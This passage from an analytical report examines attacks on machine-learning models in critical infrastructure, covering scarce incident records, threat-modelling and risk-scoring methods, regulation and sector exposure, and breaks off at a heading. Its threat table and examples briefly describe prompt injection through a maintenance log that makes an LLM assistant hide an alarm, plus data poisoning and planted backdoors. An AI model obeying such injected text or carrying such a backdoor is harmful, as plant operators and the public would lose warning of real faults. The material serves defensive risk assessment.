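Kumar and colleagues also asked each organisation which attack would harm it most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose model theft. Two chose evasion, the attack that researchers on industrial detectors have studied most, and none chose evasion with physical objects or a supply chain attack. Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations had no cars or drones. A water company with thousands of sensors might well have answered differently. The questions also measured preparation and worry,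 which are poor indicators of how many attacks occur.

In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compiled 32 actual incidents from earlier reports and cases they gathered themselves. Many resulted from a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy. Grosse and colleagues add that published accounts leave out important facts about the company and its AI system, so the attackers' motives often remain unclear.

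Later interview studies suggest that practitioners remained unprepared. One from 2021 took its title from a practitioner's remark, "I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems", and another from 2023 quotes someone as saying, "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy". The newest study to build on this work, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), compares the views of the two groups. None of these studies can replace a survey of control-room engineers, who would be the people to notice an attack on a plant's model.

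### Whether real attackers compute gradients

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, criticises much of the research on adversarial attacks. It argues that real attackers use simple tactics to defeat systems that use machine learning, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against sophisticated attacks. It recommends that researchers define their threat models more precisely and consider what an attack costs the attacker.

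The argument applies to a waterworks. An intruder who can already command the pumps gains little from fooling a demand forecaster. An intruder who wants to hide can try replaying an old recording or setting off false alarms until the operators ignore them. The database incidents also fit the argument. Of the 12 that Foundjem and colleagues studied, only the two Tesla entries involve attackers with full knowledge of the model, and both were the work of researchers.

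In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compared the assumptions behind the six most-studied attacks with how 271 industry practitioners used AI. The conditions for all six occur in practice, but researchers often assume the attacker has access to information that is seldom available. For a plant's anomaly detector, this supports studying an attacker with partial knowledge, as Erba and colleagues did.

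According to one of the experts Sabin interviewed, an attacker once had to buy a controller or study its manuals to attack it, and AI now shortens that work. AI could also make it easier to train a substitute model from stolen plant data and compute an attack on it. Free software for computing altered inputs already exists.

The paper's title is also easy to misread as a claim that models are safe. A prompt injection needs only a sentence, and replaying readings from four sensors was enough to reduce a water detector's recall in the testbed recordings. Neither attack requires computing a gradient. If real attackers do prefer simple methods, defenders should test their models against those first.

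### Rare attacks or unnoticed ones

Cases may be scarce because attackers usually have easier routes than attacking models, or because attacks on models go undetected. The 2026 attacks on utilities favour the first explanation, since the intruders disrupted water supplies through ordinary weaknesses in controllers and had no obvious need to deceive a model.

Lee's account of industrial networks favours the second. Many operators rely on office monitoring that does not cover OT, or have invested so little in monitoring that they cannot establish afterwards what happened in an incident. According to Dragos figures he cites, companies with comprehensive monitoring of their control networks detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and companies that buy it probably have better security in other ways too.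 Still, operators learn of ransomware through the demand for money, and no such demand would alert them to a poisoned forecaster that wastes a little fuel every day.

Simple arithmetic shows how little an empty record can prove. Suppose that attackers carried out *A* attacks on infrastructure models, and that each had a probability *d* of ending up in a public record. The expected number of recorded cases is *A* × *d*. If the cases are independent and *d* is small, the chance of finding none is about e^(−*Ad*), which falls to 5% when *Ad* reaches 3. An empty record is therefore reasonable evidence only that

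*A* < 3/*d*.

For a case to become public, staff have to notice something wrong, investigators have to trace it to the model, and the operator has to disclose it. If the probabilities of these steps were 20%, 20% and 25%, the overall probability *d* would be 1%, and an empty record would be compatible with as many as 300 attacks. If *d* were 10%, the upper limit would be 30. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why the number of known cases is a poor guide to the number of attacks without an estimate of *d*.

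The value of *d* also depends on the attack. A blackout brings in investigators and reporters, whereas a slightly more expensive generator schedule may look like the result of a bad forecast. If there are no known cases of attacks on models causing serious disruption, it is therefore more likely that such attacks are rare than that they went unrecorded. The lack of known cases is very weak evidence that slow poisoning, model theft and small manipulations of cost are rare.

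Operators could measure part of *d* directly. With permission and suitable safeguards, a test team could feed disguised readings to a copy of a plant's detector, send its alarms to the usual staff, and count how often anyone notices a problem and traces its cause. If staff found 18 of 20 planted attacks, years without discovering a real attack would be good evidence that attacks are rare, but if they found only 2, it would be weak evidence.

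Comparing plants would also help show whether attacks are rare or common but unnoticed. Plants that log every model input and keep independent copies of their sensor readings should find more attacks than other plants if many go unnoticed, and about as few if attacks are rare.

Known intrusions offer another test, because an attacker was definitely present. Investigators could check whether the intruder altered a model, its training data or its input readings. If they examined 50 intrusions at plants that use such models and found no interference, the true share of such intrusions involving interference would probably be below about 6%. This test would work only where the plant had kept the original readings and a copy of the model, and Lee's account suggests that many plants would not have these records.

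## Threat modelling and risk scoring

Threat modelling is a procedure for working out which attacks could do harm in a particular system. Risk scoring then ranks those attacks, because no operator can fix everything at once. Operators need both because they cannot look up how much danger a particular plant is in. The experiments tested other people's detectors, under assumptions that may not hold at that plant, and the incident records contain no confirmed attack on a model in a working utility.

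### From an inventory to a list of threats

Suppose a small water company uses three models. A detector looks for leaks and closed valves in the pipes, and the company retrains it every month on readings from its data historian. A forecaster predicts tomorrow's demand from past consumption and a weather feed, so that the pumps can fill the reservoirs overnight. An LLM assistant reads the maintenance log and summarises the day's alarms.

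A water company starts threat modelling by listing its assets, which include far more than its machine-learning models. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 parts of a machine-learning system, including the raw data store, the labelling process, the archive of trained models and the checks on a new model before release. That list is based on Uber's and Google's platforms, so the water company must add its sensors, controllers and valves.

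Next, the company draws a diagram of how data move between these parts. The diagram shows that a flow reading reaches the detector twice, once live and again at the monthly retraining. It also marks where data arrive from outsiders, such as the weather supplier and the contractors who write in the log.

Protecting a plant's data historian is the first recommendation of *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). To damage a plant precisely, an attacker has to understand its process almost completely, and some past attackers spent as long as seven months inside a network before acting. Historian data could shorten that work. In one experiment the brief describes, researchers modelled a water testbed from historian data alone, tried random combinations of settings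 on the model and found 27 attacks that made a simulated tank overflow. The attacks also worked on the testbed, although the experiment left out mechanical safeguards that might have prevented damage.

Cary and Cebul worry mostly about an attacker reading the historian. The attacker could also use the stolen data to train a substitute for the company's detector. Write access is a separate danger, because the detector will learn from whatever data the historian holds next month. The company should therefore list read access and write access as separate entry points.

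The company then lists its possible attackers. Cary and Cebul expected that only states already able to attack industrial systems would gain from machine learning, since an attacker still has to master proprietary protocols and place code at the right points in the network. Even skilled groups make mistakes. In 2017, faulty malware shut down a Saudi oil and gas plant before the attackers could use their access to its safety controllers to cause physical damage. Cary and Cebul's judgement was reasonable in 2020, but the AI-generated scripts that US agencies described in August 2026 have lowered the skill required, and a company should no longer rule out weaker groups for lack of skill.

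Finally, the company matches attack classes to entry points and notes what each attack would lead to.

| Entry point | Plausible attacker | Attack class | Consequence | What might still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow sensor at an unguarded station | Intruder on site | Evasion | The detector misses a closed valve | A second meter on another cable |
| Historian, write access | Group inside the company network | Poisoning | The detector learns sabotage as normal | A protected copy of older, clean data |
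| Historian, read access | The same group, or a thief with a backup | Preparation for evasion | The attacker practises on a substitute | Little, once the data are gone |
| Weather feed | Someone who has compromised the supplier | Evasion or plain data tampering | Reservoirs are too low in the morning | Level gauges and spare pumping capacity |
| Maintenance log | Contractor with a login | Prompt injection | The operator never hears of an alarm | A separate alarm screen |

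A catalogue of attack techniques helps to catch omissions at this stage. CISA and its partners advise security teams that already use ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attack techniques, to add ATLAS. But a catalogue doesn't show how likely each attack is at a particular plant, and the choice of topics can distort the result. Carroll's *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository* combines ATLAS with a collection of 777 AI risks, but considers only deepfakes, poisoning and supply chains, so a water company that followed this selection would find nothing about its flow sensor. Of the 269 articles reviewed, 189 concern deepfakes and 28 poisoning.

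### Starting from the accident

The table starts with the ways an attacker can get into a system and works towards the harm that could result. Safety engineers have long used methods that focus on the failure or accident instead, and these can reveal dangers that a list of attacks leaves out.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the components one at a time and asks how each could fail, what would follow and whether anyone would notice. In the traditional version, the team scores each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores. A pipe detector that raises no alarm while a valve closes might get 8, 2 and 9, for a total score of 144.

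The frequency score of 2 may come from maintenance records and is reasonable for faults, but it does not apply to an intruder who can cause the failure at will. Replacing it with 10 raises the product to 720. The other two scores still hold, so a plant that has done an FMEA already has much of what it needs to judge the consequences of an attack. The method's larger weakness is that it mostly considers single failures, whereas an intruder would close the valve and silence the detector together.

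System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, begins with a loss that must not happen. For the water company, this could be a district with a hospital losing its supply. The analysts then work backwards:

1. They name the hazard, a state of the plant that could lead to the loss. Here it is too little flow in the district's main pipe.
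2. They draw who controls the flow and what information each controller receives. The operator can open the valve, and relies on the readings, the detector's alarms and the assistant's summary.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. A command may be missing when the plant needs it, harmful when given, badly timed, or too long or short. In this case, the operator fails to reopen the valve.
4. They ask what could cause that. The flow reading may be false, the detector may have learned from poisoned data, or the assistant may have left the alarm out.

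Three rows of the earlier table lead to the same missing command. A separate flow meter with its own alarm in the control room would help against all three, and against an ordinary fault. Someone working row by row might have bought a separate defence for each. The analysis may also lead to a mechanical remedy. As Cary and Cebul point out, an attacker cannot reach a pressure release valve over the network if the valve is not connected to it.

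STPA does not produce probabilities, so the company cannot use it to decide which cause to deal with first. It also finds only the causes of losses that the analysts have listed. An analysis that listed only physical injury would miss the theft of patient records.

### Attack graphs and expert weights

An attack graph shows the steps an attacker must complete and how they depend on one another. MulVAL, an open-source program, uses network scans and databases of known software flaws to work out every route to a chosen target. It treats a training file like any other file, so it cannot show that altering the file also changes the model's later decisions. Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL with rules that capture this. One rule allows poisoning only if the attacker can write to the training data and has similar data on which to train a substitute model, and if the owner keeps retraining the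 original model.

If a step needs several conditions, the program multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several routes is enough, and the routes are independent, the chance of success is

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…,

where *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the chances of the separate routes. The risk is this likelihood multiplied by the impact.

The paper's example is a small company network with a model that customers can query over the internet. One attack route is to query the model until an evasion attack works. This has a likelihood of 0.61 and an impact of 0.33, so the risk is about 0.20. The other route is to take over a web server (likelihood 0.71), break into the training data store (0.61) and poison the model (0.35). Its impact is higher, at 0.66, but multiplying that by the three likelihoods gives a risk of only 0.10. Bitton and colleagues therefore recommend closing the query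 route first.

The same figures show how much each repair would achieve. With both routes open, the attacker succeeds about 67% of the time. Closing the poisoning route reduces this to 61%, while closing the query route reduces it to 15%. Scoring each flaw separately would not reveal this difference. The graph would be different at most plants, because an anomaly detector seldom answers queries from the internet, so the poisoning route might be the only one left.

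However, nobody measured these probabilities. The values 0.71, 0.61 and 0.35 come from a standard scoring system for ordinary software flaws, where they stand for low, medium and high difficulty. The paper's formula and example also conflict on how to apply them to attacks on models. The formula gives 0.35 to an attack that performs well and 0.71 to one that performs badly, while the example does the reverse. The formula is probably a mistake, but anyone who followed it would get 0.203 for the poisoning route and 0.201 for the query route, and would fix the poisoning route first instead of the query route.

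Bitton and colleagues also give each type of attack a severity score, with weights from the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). Experts find it hard to weigh twenty factors at once, so in AHP they compare two at a time. Suppose an expert judges that the model file is 3 times as hard to access as the training data, and the training data is 2 times as hard to access as a sensor. The model file should then be 6 times as hard to access as the sensor, and the weights are 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9 respectively. If the expert answers 2 instead of 6, the answers conflict, and the expert has to revise them if they conflict too much.

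Eight specialists in adversarial machine learning and cybersecurity answered the questionnaire. They considered access to the model file the hardest to obtain, with a weight of 0.144, compared with 0.008 for access to sensor data. Attacks that require little of the attacker therefore score high. Extracting a model through queries scored 8.0 out of 10 and evasion using only the model's final decisions scored 7.9, while white-box poisoning scored 5.6.

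A process engineer might weigh these factors differently. The paper's example of sensor access is putting an altered object in front of a camera, which is much easier than reaching a flow meter inside a guarded plant. The specialists also rated denial of service well below tampering and disclosure, but a missing answer may be as harmful as a wrong one when a controller needs an answer every second. The scheme also leaves out physical harm, so tampering counts the same whether the model sets a chlorine dose or the date of the next pump inspection.

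### FRAME and its six tests

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, automate most of the work for owners who know their own system but not adversarial machine learning. The owner chooses one attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire about the model, the attacker's opportunities and the damage that different attacks would do. A language model rewrites the questions to suit the system. The program then scores a fixed list of attacks:

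*S* = 10 × *L* × *I*,

*L* = 1 − (1 − *F_d R_d*)(1 − *F_p R_p*).

*S* is the risk score, *L* the likelihood and *I* the impact. *F* is how feasible the attack is at this site, and *R* is its success rate in published research. The subscript *d* stands for a digital attack, for example through a software interface, and *p* for a physical one, such as a sticker on a sign.

The program calculates *F* by multiplying the owner's answers, each between 0 and 1, for everything the attack requires. If the attacker can probably alter a sensor (0.8) but will seldom see the detector's response (0.25), the product is 0.2. A single 0 removes the attack from the list, so the list will omit evasion if the owner wrongly believes that nobody can alter the sensors.

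The program then takes logarithms and rescales the results so that the easiest attack on the system gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. If a new safeguard halved the feasibility of every attack, the rescaled values would therefore barely change. The scores can rank the attacks on one model, but they are a poor basis for comparing two models or showing that a plant has become safer. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless suggest merging the lists when a system has several models.

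The success rates come from another language model's summaries of papers. A manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications. When the program finds no close match for a system, as will often happen with a water company's detector, it uses less similar ones. Published rates can mislead even for the same kind of model. The road-sign attacks, for example, mostly failed on commercial cars.

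Shapira and colleagues applied FRAME to six real systems, of which three were for online shopping, one filtered email and two were in telecommunications. One telecom system steers mobile traffic in an open radio access network, and the assumed attacker controls a group of infected phones. The highest-scoring threat, at 7.0, was a backdoor planted through normal-looking traffic that the model later learns from. The other telecom system decides which beams a communications satellite switches on. Its highest-scoring threat was evasion, at 7.4, and attacks that slow the model down scored above 6 because it has to decide in real time.

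The developers of each system agreed with the rankings, and three specialists gave them an average of 9 out of 10. This support is weaker than it appears, because the developers had supplied the answers the rankings depend on, and the specialists saw the program's list before they judged it. The test would have been better if the specialists had ranked the threats before seeing the list. They did find one important gap: the questionnaire has no question about how many queries an attack needs. That number may matter little for an online shop, but it could rule out an attack on a slow plant detector.

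FRAME can also recalculate the risk after a defence, but its method overstates how much the defence reduces risk. It multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate after adversarial training, even though the old score already includes the success rate before training. In the shopping example, the rate after training is 30%, so the score falls by 70%, from 5.984 to 1.795. If training cuts the success rate from 60% to 30%, the risk should fall by only half.

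### How weights decide a ranking

Many organisations use a simpler method, a weighted sum of feasibility and impact. Suppose the water company rates both from 1 to 5. Threat A is a false note in the maintenance log that makes the assistant leave out an alarm. It scores 4 for feasibility and 2 for impact, because the alarm still shows on another screen. Threat B is poisoning through the historian, which scores 2 for feasibility and 5 for impact.

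| Weight on feasibility | Weight on impact | Threat A | Threat B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.8 | B |

The plant is the same in every row. A security team that deals with intrusions every week may prefer the weights in the first row, and a safety engineer those in the last. Small changes in the scores can also change the ranking. Under the first row's weights, lowering threat A's feasibility from 4 to 3 reduces its weighted score to 2.7 and puts B ahead. Multiplying feasibility by impact avoids the choice of weights and gives 8 for A and 10 for B, but it treats a 4 as exactly twice a 2, which nobody has established.

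The eight specialists in Bitton and colleagues' study agreed strongly for such a questionnaire. They reached 0.75 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.71 between two experts' rankings. This agreement does not show that the rankings are correct, because people who have read the same papers can make the same mistakes, and those papers are mostly about images.

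The decimals also make a score such as 5.984 look like a measurement, though it began as someone's choice among a few answers on a form. To test whether threats that score 6 cause more harm than those that score 3, researchers would need many plants and many known attacks. They have neither, so nobody can say how well any of these methods predicts harm.

Defenders of scoring can reply that a company has to divide its budget anyway, and that without a method it will follow whoever argues most forcefully. If the weights are written down, colleagues can at least object to them. Bitton and colleagues add that a graph takes account of the actual network, unlike a general list of dangerous flaws. Shapira and colleagues would point out that some owners have no specialist to ask.

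These are good reasons to score threats, but the second decimal place of a score is unreliable. An operator needs a ranking that holds under reasonable changes to the inputs, which is easy to check. In the attack-graph example, the query route stays ahead unless its likelihood drops from 0.61 to about 0.30. A team that is confident the likelihood is at least 0.4 can act on the ranking without knowing the true value. In the water company's case, the ranking depends on whether feasibility deserves more than 60% of the weight, so the company should treat both threats as urgent or find out more about them. Testing a copy of the detector with planted attacks could replace some of the guesses with measurements.

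The people who approve the spending also need to see the uncertainty. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, explains how organisations can feed technical risk registers into the overall risk profile that their leaders use. If that profile shows only the score of 3.4, leaders cannot know that a different pair of weights would have reversed the ranking.

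### What authorities ask for

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. Most official advice on the subject is voluntary, including the joint guidance from CISA and its partners.

That guidance includes a table of ten risks with their effects on a plant and pointers to remedies. The first row covers attacks, including manipulated data and prompt injection. Most of the others cover problems that can arise without an attacker, such as drift, confusing alarms, lost skills and poor compatibility with old equipment. The table gives no likelihoods or ranking, so it can serve as a checklist but not as a risk assessment. The guidance also works through a fictional case in which a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists for this case is that the company might replace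 equipment too early. It omits the risk that someone alters the readings and a failing generator keeps running.

CISA recommends testing a model first on equipment built for tests, then on realistic systems outside production, with real hardware where possible, and only then in the plant. Operators should also have specialists attack the model regularly. They should decide in advance how poor the model's output may become before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and add the steps for bypassing the model to their emergency plans. This threshold helps only if something other than the model measures the model's performance, because a successful evasion attack leaves the model's output looking normal.

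The guidance warns against relying on language models for safety decisions and advises against letting any AI control equipment without a person in the loop. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the model and the model has no standing connection back in. The guidance also advises buyers to ask vendors where a product contains AI, whether it works without the internet and how to switch the AI off. The agencies acknowledge that current technical standards for AI mostly suit office systems.

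NIST is preparing more specific advice. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile for infrastructure operators, based on NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. The profile is meant to cover resistance to attack at every stage of a model's life, predictable behaviour and safe failure. The note asks operators for examples and for gaps in existing advice. It sets out aims but no tests or thresholds that a plant could apply. In November 2026 NIST also issued a draft successor to the attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, meant as a common vocabulary for later guides on assessing security. A third draft applies the agency's cybersecurity framework to AI (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment*).

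The European Union has gone further with a law, the AI Act of 2024. It treats a system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example, but excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. A program that monitors a pipe would probably count if it were sold to find dangerous pressure changes, but would not if it were sold only to spot intruders.

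Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records, allow for human oversight and, where appropriate, protect against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Companies that use the systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee them and keep the logs for at least six months. In the original text, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so operators have to check the amended timetable as well as the original law. The original text exempts most systems already on the market by the starting date until their design changes significantly, which matters in plants that keep equipment for decades.

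The Act also requires makers to report serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about them. Over time, these reports could supply some of the outcome data that risk scores lack, but only for incidents that someone traces to the AI system.

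## Which sectors are most exposed

Risk scores usually compare the threats to one organisation. Governments and insurers also need to compare whole sectors, for instance to decide whether hospitals or power grids should get the next round of security funding. One way is to estimate each sector's exposure from how much it relies on models, how easily an attacker can reach them, how bad a wrong output would be, and whether operators can fall back on other means.

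A sector's reliance on machine learning depends on how many models it uses and what it does with their output. A forecast that an engineer reads every morning creates less reliance than a program that automatically brakes a car.

Reachability here means how easily an attacker can get to a model's inputs, training data and parameters, which may be easier or harder to reach than the sector's other equipment. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment should never have been on the internet, or had a default password or none. The attackers reached controllers, but a water company that uses no models is not exposed to attacks on models, however insecure its controllers are. In cars, attackers can reach a model's inputs even if the manufacturer closes its network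 completely, because the car's camera still picks up whatever someone has stuck to a road sign.

Severity covers how many people a wrong output harms, how badly, and whether anyone can undo it. Fallback is mostly a question of time. If operators need a time *n* to notice that a model is wrong and a time *s* to switch to another method, and the wrong output does harm after a time *h*, the fallback works only if

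*n* + *s* < *h*.

If a reservoir holds 12 hours of water and a crew needs one hour to open a valve by hand, manual operation protects the town as long as someone notices the problem within 11 hours. In a car, the time available may be a second or two.

Sectors can rank very differently on the four parts. A serious reactor accident would be far worse than a missed card fraud, so nuclear power ranks above finance on severity. But finance ranks higher on reachability, because every card payment is an input to a bank's fraud detector, while few outsiders can get near a model in a nuclear plant.

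### Government assessments without a level of risk

An executive order of October 2023 gave nine US federal agencies 90 days to assess the AI risks in the sectors they oversee. They submitted 17 assessments, covering all 16 sectors and one subsector. GAO checked them against six activities that it considers the foundation of a risk assessment.

| Activity | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
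| Describe the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify remedies | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match remedies to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The level of risk depends on both how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. According to GAO, only one of the 17 assessments estimated likelihood, and none identified its sector's risks completely, so they cannot be used to rank the sectors by risk. GAO's report does not rank them either, because it withholds the names of the sectors behind each finding as potentially sensitive.

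The agencies blamed the short deadline, fast-changing technology and incomplete guidance from DHS. CISA officials added that there was little historical data on AI in the sectors. This shortage of data is the hardest of these problems to fix, because agencies cannot estimate probabilities without data, even if they are given a better form.

DHS revised its template in August 2024. The new version includes risks that cross sectors and percentages or rankings, but still does not fully cover likelihood. DHS then promised further guidance by the end of March 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, when the second round of assessments was due. In February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with completion expected on 31 March 2027, because the government had paused the underlying policy on infrastructure security for a wider review.

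In the first round, the agencies reported that their sectors had adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated. The older automation may still be in place, so operators could fall back on it without switching to full manual control. The agencies also listed more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, but the list does not show how many companies have adopted them.

The European Union's AI Act classifies safety components in both waterworks and power grids as high-risk, so it does not rank sectors.

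### Why counting papers does not measure danger

*Adversarial machine learning: a review of methods, tools, and critical industry sectors* (Pelekis, Koutroubas and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks, defences and evaluation methods in four fields: vehicles, digital health care, electric power and energy, and systems built on language models. The last is a technology that any of the other three might use. The abstract does not rank the four by danger, and the list does not include water, telecommunications or finance.

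Vehicles, hospitals and power grids get the most attention, but this may partly reflect how easily researchers can obtain data on them rather than how much danger they are in. Anyone can download road images, medical scans and the standard test grids, whereas banks and telephone companies rarely publish their customers' records.

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026) shows how much a count of publications depends on the method used. Its search for attacks on industrial machine learning found 5,198 publications, of which 157 remained after a check of titles and abstracts, and 50 were included in the final review. Two of those 50 came from a further search that put more weight on "ICS", the abbreviation for industrial control systems. The search terms would miss most work on hospitals and banks, and the preference for journal articles underrepresents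 computer security, where much of the leading research appears at conferences.

The datasets also affect the count. The review names SWaT, WADI and NSL-KDD as realistic industrial benchmarks. SWaT and WADI both come from one university in Singapore, so the water sector looks well studied largely because one laboratory shares its data. NSL-KDD contains traffic from a simulated 1990s computer network and no data from an industrial process, so a paper that uses it may count as industrial research without studying an industrial system.

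Two of the review's headline figures have similar problems. It reports that attacks on a model's most influential inputs cut accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points, which matches the losses Anthi and colleagues measured on one small power system. It also reports an attack that reduced detection from 100% to 0%, but the detector followed fixed rules, so the result is not evidence about a learned model.

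A better test would compare the number of papers on each sector before and after a large dataset is published. Companies adopt models gradually, so a sudden jump in papers just afterwards would suggest that the data caused it. Until someone separates the effect of available data from that of adoption, a high count is good evidence that researchers have found weaknesses in a kind of model, but a low count is not evidence of safety because researchers may have lacked the data to look.

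### What adoption surveys count

Ranking sectors by their reliance on machine learning would require data on how many companies in each sector use models and for what. The newest industrial figures come from surveys of security staff. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) announces a survey in which 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning to use AI for OT security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one such purpose. The larger figure is a poor measure of reliance because it includes companies that only plan to use AI and have no such system to attack yet. Nozomi also sells security products and helped pay for the survey.

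A November 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, found that 33% of respondents were deploying AI or automation to make up for staff shortages. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that real-time threat and anomaly detection was the most common investment, at 42%. A plant that installs a detector because it is short of staff will also have too few people to watch the readings as a fallback when someone deceives the detector.

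These headline figures combine different industries and concern security, so they do not show whether electricity companies rely on models more than water companies do. They also do not cover banks' credit and fraud models. Any rating of reliance for electricity or finance is therefore a judgement based on known uses of models rather than on adoption rates.

### How many plants can run by hand

The OT Cyber Coalition, a group of security vendors, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* in November 2026, drawing on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It argues that keeping essential services running during an attack should become a central aim of US policy on AI security. According to *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026), the coalition supports this with the finding that only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours.

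The coalition's figure comes from the SANS survey and is accurate. SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could continue safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central SCADA or DCS control (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Fifteen per cent said they were fully capable, 34% said partly, and 40% did not know, which leaves about 11% for other answers.

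The share of plants fully able to run by hand could be anywhere from 15%, if none of those with a "don't know" answer can, to 55%, if all of them can, so these results don't show that 85% would fail. Among respondents who gave a definite answer, the share is about 25%. In a random sample of 696 people, chance variation would be less than 3 percentage points either way, so the "don't know" answers are a much larger source of uncertainty. They also matter in themselves, because an operator who doesn't know whether the plant can run by hand can hardly plan on it.

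The practitioners were judging their own plants, and few of their judgements were based on practice. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 29% of respondents test their recovery plans at least once a year and 16% have never formally tested them. A smaller group of senior executives answered a different question, about an attack on office IT, and all expected production to continue. Yet plant managers and front-line operators are required to attend only 58% of the exercises these executives described. Seven vendors sponsored the survey, and several sell monitoring tools, which gives them an interest in alarming results.

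The question also concerns losing much more than a model. A water company that switches off its demand forecaster still has its screens, controllers and remote valves, and can plan tomorrow's pumping from last week's consumption. For most models, the 15% therefore makes the fallback look worse than it is. The figure is more relevant if an attacker has falsified the readings, because operators who cannot trust their screens have in practice lost central control, even though everything still appears to work.

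Forty-eight hours is also the wrong period for many models. It is irrelevant to a car and longer than a radiologist needs to order another scan, which can be done the same day. The time needed to notice a problem may be the greater obstacle. Respondents to the SANS survey discovered only 41% of their incidents within 24 hours. Few if any of these incidents were attacks on models, but if detection took as long at a reservoir with 12 hours of water, it would usually run dry before staff noticed the problem.

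### Energy, transport and health

Grid companies use models mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar power, and to detect faults. Operators use most of these models only for advice, but the forecasts go straight into the next day's plan. The models are most vulnerable to evasion through outside data, because forecasting requires weather reports from outside the company's network. Reserves, conventional checks on the schedule and protective relays limit the damage. These safeguards are strong on an ordinary day but weaker after a blackout. In a simulation, a forecasting error of less than 1% was enough to stop power from being restored. The severity of an attack is high because almost every other sector needs electricity.

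In road transport, perception models can steer a car without the driver's approval. If a model misreads a lane marking, the car steers accordingly, and the driver has a second or two to react. Evasion is the attack best suited to this sector because anyone can reach the roadside, although most of the altered signs that researchers tested on commercial cars had no effect. Some manufacturers have also removed a safeguard. Tesla, for example, deliberately omits radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) from its driver-assistance systems, so there is no second kind of distance sensor to check the cameras against.

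Cars may contain a second target, a machine-learning detector that looks for malicious messages on the internal network connecting the brakes, engine and steering. *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity* describes attacks on such detectors. The attacker has to alter a malicious message so that the detector accepts it but the message still causes harm, and has to send it at the right moment. Researchers have studied attackers with full, partial and no knowledge of the detector. The attacker first needs access to the car's network, so far fewer people could attempt this than could put a misleading sticker on a road.

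An attack that fools a car's vision system usually harms only the people in and around that car, but cars of the same type run the same software, so a sticker that fools one may fool thousands. Railways and aviation should be rated separately from cars, because conventional signalling keeps trains apart on most lines even if a camera model is wrong, and pilots have more time and more instruments than drivers.

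Hospital models mostly mark suspicious areas on scans or summarise records for a doctor, who makes the decision. Mirsky and colleagues showed that an attacker could alter a scan on its way through the hospital's network. An attacker could also tamper with a model before the hospital buys it. *From Simulation to Healthcare*, which describes the research project KINAITICS, covers the manipulation of imaging models through altered data, both in training and in use. The project treats the theft of patient records through email fraud as a separate problem. Such theft is probably more profitable for most criminals than attacking a model.

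In healthcare, the harm usually affects one patient at a time. Doctors can check a scan against symptoms, earlier images and laboratory results, but this protection is weaker than it appears, because radiologists made many more mistakes when given a wrong suggestion they believed came from an AI product. If many hospitals used the same compromised model, it could harm many patients before anyone noticed a pattern, because each wrong diagnosis would look like an ordinary error.

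### Water, telecommunications, finance and nuclear power

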